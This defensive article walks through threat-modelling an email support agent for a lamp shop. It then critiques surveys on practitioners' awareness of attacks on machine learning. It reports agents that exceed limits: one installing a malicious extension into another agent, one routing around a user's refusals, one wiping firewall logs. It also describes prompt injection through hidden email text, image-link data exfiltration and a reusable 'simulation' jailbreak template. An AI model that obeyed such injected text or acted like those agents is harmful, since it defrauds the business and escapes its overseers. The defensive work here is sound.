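She begins by listing the servers, software packages, databases, accounts and passwords. In an ordinary application, the code on that list largely determines what the system does. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on text that somebody could edit without releasing new code, so she needs to list that text too, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the contents of the knowledge base.

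Chu's survey divides an agent into seven layers, which can serve as a checklist: the underlying model, planning, memory, tools, other agents, outside suppliers and governance. It comes with a template for an "agent bill of materials", a machine-readable list of an agent's components. For the shop, the completed inventory includes:

- a rented language model, with its exact version and settings
- a small downloaded model that converts text into numbers, so that the agent can search the knowledge base by meaning
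- a knowledge base of manuals, the returns policy and staff notes on solved cases
- a memory, where the agent keeps notes about each customer between emails
- tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email
- a delivery-scheduling extension from another company

The web engineer would probably have found the extension but might have judged it harmless because it only books deliveries. The six agencies describe a hypothetical support agent with a similar scheduling component. An attacker who compromises that component gets the agent to use account-management functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

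### Data flows and trust boundaries

Next she draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters the system and which programs it passes through. She marks a trust boundary wherever data from people the shop does not trust enters a part of the system that it does trust. Out of habit, she draws one boundary at the mail server and another around the payment service, with the model, memory and knowledge base all on the trusted side. Asking who can write each piece of text that reaches the model leads to different boundaries.

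| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | Trusted |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Manuals and returns policy | A few named staff | Trusted, if nobody else can edit them |
| Notes on solved cases | Staff, who paste in customers' words | Untrusted |
| Memory | The agent, after reading email | Untrusted |
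| Results from the delivery extension | Another company | Untrusted |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar chatbot for a furniture shop. The paper rates the risk from the chatbot's knowledge base as low if that contains internal documents and no product reviews, partly because the company could trace a malicious entry to an employee. This reasoning does not hold for the lamp shop's notes on solved cases, because an employee who means no harm can put a customer's sentence into the knowledge base.

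All this text ends up in the same prompt, so once the prompt contains a stranger's email, the engineer has to treat the model's output as untrusted too. The most important boundary is therefore between the model and its tools. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may ask about their own order and request a refund for it, so an agent reading the customer's email should be able to do only those two things.

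### Threat list

She then writes down what an attacker could gain by crossing each boundary. From experience, she can start with forged sender addresses, infected attachments, stolen payment credentials, and customers who ask about other people's orders. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that gave out customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the system never checked who was asking. Any web engineer knows this flaw, but she has to recognise that the chatbot is a route to the database.

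The engineer is more likely to miss threats that involve only text. An email or hidden text in a PDF may instruct the agent to make a payment. An injected instruction may also make the agent include an image in its reply whose web address contains private data. When a mail program loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. Her list of threats also includes false notes in the agent's memory and thousands of long messages that somebody might send to run up the bill for the model.

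Some dishonest customers will skip all of this and claim that an intact lamp arrived broken. Human staff face the same lie, so the shop needs a fraud rule for it whether or not it uses AI.

A published catalogue helps the engineer find gaps, but she still has to decide which entries apply. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) kept five of the ten risks in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a widely used list, for tests of coding agents on a single computer. He left out memory poisoning because his set-up had no long-term memory. The lamp shop's agent does have long-term memory, so the engineer includes that risk in her review.

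### Limits on the refund tool

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its job. The developers' first refund tool accepts a bank account and an amount, so anyone who controls the model's output can send any amount to any account. The engineer asks for a tool that accepts only an order number. Ordinary code then confirms that the order belongs to the customer, takes the price from the shop's records, checks that it hasn't already been refunded, and refunds the card used for the purchase.

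An attacker can forge the sender's address, so the customer also has to log in to the shop's website before getting a refund. The code has to repeat these checks for every refund. The six agencies warn about systems that check permissions once at start-up and then keep relying on that decision after circumstances change.

A web engineer will find all this familiar, but she may wrongly trust the system prompt if the developers tell her it already forbids improper refunds, because a written rule looks much like a rule in code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested such a rule in TicketOracle, their practice application. They listed the permitted web addresses in the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others, which stopped every direct attack on all seven models. They then planted a concert review that claimed the list had been extended. The planted review worked on Llama 3.3 in six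 of ten trials without the list and in all ten with it. On GPT-oss, adding the list cut successes from five to none. Ten trials are too few to measure either effect well, but the Llama result shows that a model can fail to follow such a rule.

### Keeping the email away from the action

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that enforce this to different degrees. In one, called plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. An injection can then change the contents of a call, such as the wording of an email, but cannot add a new call. This works for an assistant that takes orders from an employee. It protects the lamp shop much less, because the stranger's email is itself the request, and the agent would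 have to read it before making a plan.

The shop can instead use the two-model arrangement described earlier for CVs. A model with no tools reads the email and outputs an order number, a reason from a fixed list, and a yes or no for whether the attached photograph shows damage. Code checks the order number's format and applies the returns policy. Any case with the reason "other" goes to a member of staff.

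Sometimes the system has to pass on free text, such as a new delivery address. The reading model can store the address under a label, which the model that controls the tools then uses without reading the customer's words. Ordinary code replaces the label with the address when it makes the call.

The reply needs similar care. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. The shop's model would then write from the checked fields, the order record and the trusted manuals, and code would delete any link or image that did not point to the shop's own site. This makes the agent less helpful, because it can't respond to the details of a complaint once the prompt is removed, and staff have to handle unusual requests.

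An attacker can still make the reading model return a false "yes" about the photograph, but the design limits the result to a refund on a real order, paid to the card used to buy the lamp.

### Approval by a person

The shop decides to require staff approval for any refund above £50. The web engineer would recognise this as a normal financial control, but software can submit many £48 refunds quickly. She therefore adds limits, enforced in code, of one automatic refund per customer per month and £500 a day for the agent as a whole.

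She also has to ask whether the person will really check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do; some reports involved both. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often approval fails in general.

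According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products already in use show only a raw command on a single line. The shop's approver should see the amount, the original email and photograph, and the customer's earlier refunds. The agent's summary is not enough, since the attacker may have influenced it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links past actions to their combined consequence instead of listing them by time, as a conventional log would. An approver using it could see that six harmless-looking refunds all went to one address.

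A refusal must also stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another route and carried on. At the shop, code should record the refusal against the order and block every other way of paying the refund, including store credit. Having a second model review refunds would save staff time, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission when the request was ambiguous.

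### Model files, sandboxes and logs

The engineer already checks where software packages come from, and she can do the same for the downloaded search model. The model's publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The shop computes the hash again and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. A match shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. Like a hash alone, the signature does not rule out that the model was poisoned before it was signed.

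The shop rents its language model, so it has no model file to check. It can ask the supplier for a fixed, dated version and rerun its tests before moving to a new one. Otherwise the supplier could change the model without changing its name, and last month's test results would be from a different system.

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. The shop opens attachments in a sandbox that contains no passwords and can't connect to the payment service. If a malicious PDF takes over the program that reads it, the attacker still can't reach customer records. A sandbox can't stop an improper refund made through the permitted tool.

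The shop's existing logs record logins, errors and payments, so an improper refund would appear as an ordinary payment by the agent's account. The six agencies warn that such records can look legitimate and delay detection. The engineer asks the developers to log the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the model's version and output, and every tool call with its result. Each refund record must also identify the email that led to the refund. The agent must not be able to edit these logs. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does so because its permissions allow it.

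### Which controls have measurements behind them

Gore tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, before and after adding four kinds of control. He gave each test one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result. Readers can work out the number of tests in each category from his scores.

| Control | Tests | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious content | 9 | 67% → 67% | 61% → 61% |
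| Scanner for agent extensions | 6 | 58% → 100% | 17% → 75% |
| Restriction on tools | 2 | 50% → 100% | 50% → 50% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58% → 100% | 50% → 83% |

The filter reacted in only one of the nine tests meant for it, and it flagged the extension scanner as an attack. Gore tested whether each control worked at a basic level, so a score of 100% is little evidence that a control would stop a determined attacker. The tool result comes from only two tests, so it is little more than an anecdote. Still, the sandbox helped both agents, and one accident suggests why. Gore asked a third agent to install a malicious extension that the agent couldn't support. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the extension there.

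### Testing the agent

The engineer can test the ordinary code without the model. She replaces the model with a short script that calls every tool with the worst inputs she can think of, such as another customer's order number, a repeated refund or a twelfth refund on the same day. If the code rejects each of these calls, it will also reject the same call from a hijacked model.

She also needs to know how often an email can mislead the real model. She sends 300 hostile emails, each in a fresh session, and counts an attack as successful if the agent pays an improper refund. None succeeds. This result only puts an upper limit on the success rate, though a web engineer might report that the attack no longer works.

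The formula given earlier for repeated attempts also works in reverse. To get a 95% upper bound, she finds the success rate p at which 300 independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of all failing:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.00994

For a large number of attempts n, the upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here that is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who sent 10,000 hostile emails would succeed about 100 times, and the test can't rule that out. To bring the bound down to one success in 10,000 emails, the engineer would need about 30,000 attempts without a successful attack. In the TicketOracle study, no successes in ten trials would give an upper bound of about 26% even if the trials were independent, and the researchers ran all ten in one conversation.

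100 improper refunds at £50 each would cost the shop up to £5,000. The daily limit caps the loss at £500 a day whatever the model's true success rate, so the engineer can rely on the limit more than on her test.

Real attackers also break the assumption of independence, because they can resend an email that worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

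Suppose each attack email sent to the shop's model has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 emails would produce about 50 successes. But if an attacker finds an email after 200 attempts that works half the time, resending it for the remaining 9,800 would produce about 4,900 successes, unless something stopped them. The competition figures don't reflect this, because the organisers removed exact duplicates before counting.

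Attackers can also reuse one another's attacks. With only small changes, one template that told the model it was inside a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. Competitors had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each had only one turn, whereas a customer can read the shop's reply and write again.

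A fixed collection of old attacks is a poor test of a new defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. They exceeded 90% success against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found almost no successful attacks. The engineer should give testers the design, let them see why an attempt failed, and give them time to try again. She should report the effort as well as the result, for example that three testers found no working attack in five days.

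### Monitoring

A web engineer would set alerts for crashes, failed logins and unusual traffic. An email can mislead the agent without causing any of these, and the agent's reply to the customer may look normal too. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, when competitors got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, its final reply also met the conditions for hiding the attack about 53% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 24%.

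The shop therefore has to watch what the agent does. Useful alerts include a refund just below £50, several emails with nearly identical text, and a sudden rise in photographs marked as damaged. Refused tool calls should also raise an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Somebody has to be on duty to use it, which a shop that closes at weekends may overlook.

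### When an attack succeeds

On Monday morning, the finance team finds that the agent issued ten refunds of £48 on Saturday and ten more on Sunday. Each customer had sent a photograph of an intact lamp, but hidden text in the emails had led the reading model to report damage. The daily limit worked, but the shop has lost £960.

The web engineer would look for an infected machine, change passwords and search the code for a bug. Here the machines are clean and the code did what its authors intended. She may also be tempted to restart the agent or clear its memory, which could destroy evidence. Before that, responders should save:

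- the original emails with their headers and attachments, because hidden text may disappear when someone forwards or copies them
- the complete prompts, including the system prompt and retrieved passages
- the model's exact version and settings
- copies of the memory and knowledge base
- the tool calls, their results and any approvals

With these, responders can replay an email many times and measure how often it works, since a single failed replay proves little. If the supplier has replaced the model since Saturday, even repeated replays may not show what happened.

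To contain the attack, they disable the refund tool in code and cancel its payment credential, while the agent continues to answer questions about deliveries. Telling the model to stop issuing refunds would leave the decision to the model, which the attacker has already misled. They also move the hostile emails out of the inbox so that the agent won't process them again, and search for other messages from the same senders. They then restore the memory and knowledge base to copies from before the first hostile email. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, Australian government guidance, calls for such shutdown and rollback mechanisms. It also calls for secure removal of agents no longer in use, which might otherwise keep their access.

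Staff must be able to do all this without going through the agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described a case in August 2026 in which an automated safety check let a coding agent start a malicious program. The agent detected the problem, but the same check blocked its command to stop the program.

Some actions cannot be undone. That month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. No attacker was involved, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. The lamp shop likewise cannot reverse a refund once the money reaches a customer's card. Holding each refund for a day would give staff time to cancel it.

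No patch will remove the weakness the attackers used, though blocking their exact wording may help for a few hours. The shop can tell the model's supplier, and the authorities where the law requires it, but it has to change its own process before it restores automatic refunds. It could have staff inspect the photographs, or wait until the lamp comes back before refunding the customer. The engineer adds the weekend's emails and new variations of them to her tests, then runs the whole set again. If the owner still wants the agent to judge photographs, the owner has to decide how much the shop can afford to lose in a day, and the engineer sets the limit in code to that amount.

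## What practitioners know about these attacks

The engineer in the lamp-shop example knew what to add to her usual review. Since about 2020, researchers have been trying to find out how many people in real organisations know as much. They have mostly questioned ML practitioners, who build or run machine-learning systems and seldom have a security role. People in either profession can be skilled at their own work and still have an awareness gap. For example, an ML practitioner may not know that an outsider can poison the training data, and a security engineer may not know that a model's weights can hide a backdoor. The two groups need to learn different things, so a survey of one is a poor guide to the other.

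The larger academic studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, before language-model agents came into wide use, and none included questions about prompt injection. They are best read as a record of what people knew when the typical target was a classifier. Most of the newer evidence comes from industry surveys.

### How many had heard of the attacks

The Microsoft paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues draws on interviews at 28 organisations, most of them based in the United States or Europe. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. All 28 said AI security mattered to their business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst named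 targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

The paper gives two versions of its main result. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The figure in the findings section is 22 of 25, which excludes three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer. The larger figure seems to count those three as lacking tools. The correction changes little, since the shares are 89% and 88%. But a company can lack tools while its staff know the attacks well, so the five in 28 is a better measure of knowledge.

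The organisations were probably better informed than most, because the researchers chose ones with fairly mature machine-learning work and most of them were in fields where security is very important. The study included no start-ups.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed individual practitioners through an online questionnaire, advertised on social media and in machine-learning groups between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes the study as interviews with 72 people.

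The questionnaire listed four attacks: evasion, poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and impersonation (getting a model to take one person for another). Each came with a brief explanation so that participants would recognize attacks they knew by another name. More than half of the participants had heard of each attack, but 24%, about 20 people, had heard of none.

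That 24% is more likely to be too low than too high. Participants were unpaid, and the introduction told them the survey was about security and privacy awareness. Boenisch and colleagues accept that this may have attracted people already interested in the subject. Someone who has just read an explanation of an attack may also find it easy to tick "familiar".

Boenisch and colleagues also combined the answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score. They used factor analysis, which looks for a single hidden quantity behind answers that tend to go together, and scaled the result so that the least aware participant scored 0 and the most aware scored 1. The median was 0.39, and the paper calls awareness "relatively low". The score alone can't establish that, because it compares participants only with each other. A median of 0.39 means that the middle participant scored closer to the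 least aware person than to the most aware one, whether they all knew a lot or a little.

The score is more useful for comparing people within the sample. It rose with years of experience in machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who developed their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. The researchers found no effect of academic degree or company size. About 65% of participants said that securing their models was important or very important, but that opinion had a correlation of only 0.07 with the awareness score, too small to distinguish from zero. Persuading practitioners that security matters may therefore do little for their knowledge unless someone also teaches them about the attacks.

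Most participants had learned about the subject through practice (73%) or self-study (67%), and fewer in workshops (36%) or at university (30%). They could choose several answers. Up to half had used general defences such as access control and data cleaning, but few had used adversarial training, and most did not know differential privacy.

The participant whose words became the paper's title added that the systems were for research, not production. This is a reasonable excuse if nobody outside the laboratory can reach the model or its data, because an awareness gap does not always put a system at risk. The gap becomes dangerous when somebody later turns the research model into a product.

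*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey, of 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. The researchers found most of them by sending direct messages in online communities for machine learning. Of the practitioners, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security and 29% of adversarial machine learning.

Interviews by Bieringer and colleagues show that people do not always judge their own knowledge well. One participant who claimed to know a lot about adversarial machine learning described poisoning as affecting "the neural network", although it works on many kinds of model. Another reported no background in security or adversarial machine learning but correctly explained model extraction, saying that somebody could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and train a model on them. These are only two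 people, but their answers are a reason to treat every self-reported figure as approximate.

### Ordinary threats and machine-learning threats run together

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They had wanted to include large firms, but two multinationals refused after assessing the risk of taking part. In interviews of about 40 minutes, participants described one of their projects, drew its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and discussed where an attacker might strike. The interviewers brought up particular attacks only after this, so they could see what people thought of without help, which they could not have learned from a checklist. Five of the 15 mentioned no attack on machine learning until asked.

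When participants did discuss such attacks, they often confused them with ordinary security problems. One thought that membership inference would require logging in to the company's computer, but an attacker only needs to query the model. Another heard the word "backdoor" and thought of a malicious Python package, a confusion that arises partly because researchers borrowed the word from ordinary software security. Malicious packages are also a real danger to machine-learning systems, but mistaking one attack for another leads to the wrong defence, such as relying on strong passwords to prevent membership inference.

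Participants took it for granted that attackers would steal passwords or break into servers, but seven of the 15 doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability to target machine learning. One, who worked in healthcare, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model.

Participants' accounts of defences were also uneven. Thirteen mentioned some form of defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. For example, some companies had people check the model's work to improve quality, and some retrained their models to improve accuracy. A team may drop such a step to save money if it doesn't know that the step also protects the model.

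In one respect the practitioners had a better view than academic researchers, whose papers usually describe attacks on a single model in isolation. Eleven of the 15 participants described their project as a sequence of steps, six described several models or pipelines working together, and five included the larger system around them. Security engineers take a similar view when they draw data-flow diagrams. An attack that works on one model in a laboratory may fail in a larger system because another model or a person checks the output, or it may do more damage because other programs rely on that output.

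Some participants who understood the whole system could not describe a threat precisely enough for a threat model. When the interviewers asked one participant to specify a threat, the participant answered that threats were "everywhere", both inside and outside the company. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that the level of detail matters when asking people about threats.

Grosse and colleagues found similar confusion in participants' written answers. Five participants dismissed evasion by citing their training data, such as its high quality, although evasion happens after training. Six others thought evasion was relevant but not a security issue. They had seen that the model could fail but had not considered that somebody might make it fail on purpose. One of them attributed evasion to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

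### Attacks that practitioners have met

Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based systems. Twenty-four (17%) said yes. The researchers then asked for descriptions and sorted them.

| What the reply described | People |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as a botnet | 4 |
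| Nothing that could be identified | 9 |

Only five of the 139 participants (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning, and not all of these were clear. Three of the five concerned evasion. One involved job applicants who used spam to improve their chances, and the other two involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the participants doubted were intentional. The remaining two concerned poisoning. One participant wrote vaguely of systems retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

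Without the two doubtful vehicle cases, the count falls to three people, or about 2%. If those two cases count and all nine unclear replies referred to real attacks on machine learning, it rises to 14 people, or 10%. Quoting the 17% as the share of practitioners whose models have been attacked therefore overstates what the survey found.

Participants also left out some attacks at this point. One later reported seeing poisoning and evasion during an authorised security test. Another later described users who tried different comments to learn what a spam model would block, then shared what they found. The free-text replies were needed to count either case correctly, but even they only capture attacks that participants recognise. A practitioner who has never heard of evasion will probably record a successful evasion attack as an ordinary error.

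A participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study who worked in cybersecurity had seen many cases of partly automated fraud that exploited gaps in AI systems. This person thought the criminals probably did not know that their methods had an academic name. The account fits the earlier examples of wigs, masks and cropped images. It also suggests asking about attacks in plain terms, since more people are likely to recognise a question about customers who fool an identity check than one about evasion.

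Half of the practitioners in the larger survey thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. When Grosse and colleagues asked about their most pressing security challenges, again without naming any attacks, the replies included 21 mentions of machine-learning attacks and their risks, 35 of ordinary security problems and 52 of data problems. Many of the mentions of data problems were too vague to classify further. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model extraction once.

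### Which attacks seemed relevant, and why

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation to choose the one attack that would affect it most. Poisoning came first with ten choices, followed by model extraction with six. Evasion, the attack that academics had studied most, received only two. (The published counts add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so either a count is wrong or one organisation chose twice.) The researchers suspect that poisoning stood out because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to misbehave. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when it described its fear of giving customers inappropriate recommendations.

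Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate each attack separately and give a reason. The reasons are more useful than the ratings, because a reader can judge whether they make sense.

| Attack | Most common reason for calling it relevant | Most common reason for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters for the participant's application (10) | Outsiders cannot reach the training data (14) |
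| Evasion | It harms the model's performance (11) | Attackers cannot reach the inputs (11) |
| Membership inference | It amounts to a data breach (21) | It does not apply to this use (10) |
| Model extraction | The company loses intellectual property (8) | It does not apply to this use (13) |

Many of the dismissals were sound, and two amounted to brief threat models. One participant trained models only on data from the company's own clinical studies, so outsiders had little chance to tamper with the data. Another used training data that was already public, so membership inference would reveal little.

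Other reasons were weaker. One was that "no one can access the training samples", which is seldom true because somebody has to collect and label them. In the sabotage case, the partner company's employees had been given access to the data to do their job. Another participant dismissed evasion because the company used multifactor login, access controls and encryption. These don't prevent evasion if the system accepts images or documents from the public, as with the CV ranker.

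Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack in their survey to test whether participants would rate anything described as an attack as serious. In this attack, a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so as a group they could tell the difference. Some still reported high concern about it, so a few of the high ratings for real attacks may also reflect little more than a worrying description.

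Concern about an attack is a poor measure of knowledge about it. An expert may correctly decide that an attack poses no danger to a particular system, while a non-expert may worry about an attack that doesn't exist. On average, though, participants who reported knowing about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. Participants answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether learning about the attacks made people worry or worry led them to learn about the attacks.

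### A claim about security background

Kakkad and colleagues ran a more recent but much smaller industry survey. They recruited 12 working professionals through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni, and paid each $5 for a ten-minute online survey. Nine had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both.

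The paper's main finding, which its own tables do not support, is that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no difference. If true, this would be a good reason to bring security staff into machine-learning teams.

The claim is about "concern", but the tables in the appendix show how relevant participants thought security was to machine learning. A person can call security extremely relevant without being able to name an attack. The answers are also evidence against the claim. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", and the other six chose "moderately relevant". Three of the five without a security education chose "extremely relevant".

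The statistics contain a separate error. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which works out how easily chance could produce a table like the one observed. In all, four people gave the highest rating, seven the next and one the third. If a security education had no connection with the rating, any seven of the 12 people were equally likely to be the ones who had it. There are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12, and 28 of them give the published table:

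28 / 792 ≈ 0.035

Kakkad and colleagues treat this number as a p-value and call the result significant because it is below 0.05, the usual threshold. But it is only the probability of that exact table. A p-value also has to include every other table that is at least as unlikely. Those account for another 29 choices, so the correct figure is

(28 + 29) / 792 ≈ 0.07

The same calculation for three other tables gives these results:

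| Participants' background | Published value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Security work experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |

The appendix gives a different question number for the table used in the last row, but the table's published value matches the one given for machine-learning education. None of the four results falls below the 0.05 threshold. Security education and machine-learning education have the same result, and the contrast between them appeared because one incorrect figure was just below the threshold and the other just above it.

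Even a correct test could not have settled the question, because with 12 people it could detect only a very large difference. Failing to find a difference also does not mean that none exists. Security experience may well make people more alert to these attacks, but this survey is not evidence that it does.

### What 12 people can show

In a small survey, five of the 12 participants had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project, which is enough to show that such problems occur. Those who described the problems mentioned indirect access to private information, reverse engineering of embedded devices, and evasion of the step that extracts features from the input. A larger survey could offer these answers as multiple-choice options.

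Kakkad and colleagues' study of 12 professionals cannot reliably estimate how common something is. Seven of the 12 said they kept up with threats to machine learning. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random from all such professionals, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 28% to 85%. They did not choose at random, and people who answer a poster at a security conference are probably more interested in threats than most.

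The survey is more informative about how people learn. The most popular sources were the social networks X and LinkedIn. Participants also mentioned blogs, online courses, news and threat bulletins, and one read papers from an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Most said they kept up mainly for professional growth. These answers fit the finding by Boenisch and colleagues that people in their 2020 sample mostly taught themselves. Kakkad and colleagues cite 21 interviews in which Mink and others found that a lack of exposure to attacks and tools was a main obstacle to awareness.

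None of the seven respondents who said how they kept up with threats named capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants attack a practice system to obtain a hidden token. Kakkad and colleagues take this as a sign that professionals do not use these exercises to learn about attacks on machine learning. However, the questionnaire put the question only to those who kept up with threats, and it asked for a single sentence, so someone who uses several sources may have named just one. Even if all seven had listed every source, the true share who use these exercises could be as high as 35%, by the upper-bound method used earlier for the lamp shop's email tests.

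### What security professionals know

Most of the people in these studies built models, so the results mainly concern ML practitioners who lack security knowledge. The main exception is the study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who also interviewed people responsible for security. Many of these people expected the algorithms in the widely used model-building toolkits TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras to be secure against attack already. They were used to ordinary software, where they could assume that a library published by Google or Facebook had been thoroughly tested for security. But testing a toolkit's code does not protect a model later trained on poisoned data.

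David C's colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection. In both cases, experience with ordinary software led security professionals to expect a protection that did not exist. A survey that only measures whether people are "familiar" with prompt injection would not detect this problem, because people can have heard of an attack and still misunderstand it. Neither source reports how many professionals think this way.

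People who work for security companies do not necessarily know about these attacks. Of the four participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study who worked in cybersecurity, one had designed a system with the standard attacks in mind, while another could not yet imagine how evasion would work in real life. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, the 15 participants from IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as more relevant than the other participants did. However, the survey was aimed at people who work with machine learning, so these 15 may know far more about models than the average security engineer.

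More recent surveys have collected answers directly from security professionals. O'Reilly Media, a technical book publisher and online training company, surveyed 209 of them in September 2026, and *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents the findings. The form used appears to be O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which opens with the question "Are you involved with cybersecurity as part of your job?" Both a full-time security engineer and an administrator who spends an hour a week on passwords could answer yes.

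According to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026), only 11% of participants, about 23 people, worried about prompt injection. Loukides considers this low and points to a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1% of CVs. Some of the other 89% may know the attack well but work for companies where no model reads outside text, and others may have been more worried about something else. Data leaking through commercial AI tools and staff trusting unchecked AI output were each a main concern for 49%.

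Much of the survey concerns other subjects, so each result has to be read with its question in mind.

| Result in the O'Reilly survey | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 11% worried about prompt injection | Concern about the security of AI |
| The top worry about agents was excessive permissions or no clear owner | Concern about the security of AI |
| 49% worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools | Concern about how staff use AI |
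| 55% had met AI-generated phishing in the past year | Attackers' use of AI |
| Two-thirds used chatbots or copilots for research and documentation | Security staff's own use of AI |
| 7% said they had no skills gap | A mixture |

The last result is the easiest to misuse, because a training company could cite the 7% who reported no skills gap to advertise that 93% of security professionals lack AI skills. But the most common wish was to get more out of the AI tools that participants already had. A skills gap could mean wanting to write better chatbot prompts or being unable to test an agent for prompt injection, and only the second affects the security of AI. O'Reilly sells training, so it has a commercial interest in both kinds of gap. This does not make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at its finding that nearly everyone needs training.

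Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations protect AI systems. Zeltser (2026) describes the results in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. Participants most often relied on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls their organisations had built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

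Reliance on existing tools does not necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge. The lamp shop's most dependable protection was a daily refund limit in ordinary code, which required no AI security product. A company that depends on a mail filter to stop prompt injection has much less reason to rely on an existing tool, but the ranking alone does not distinguish between the two cases.

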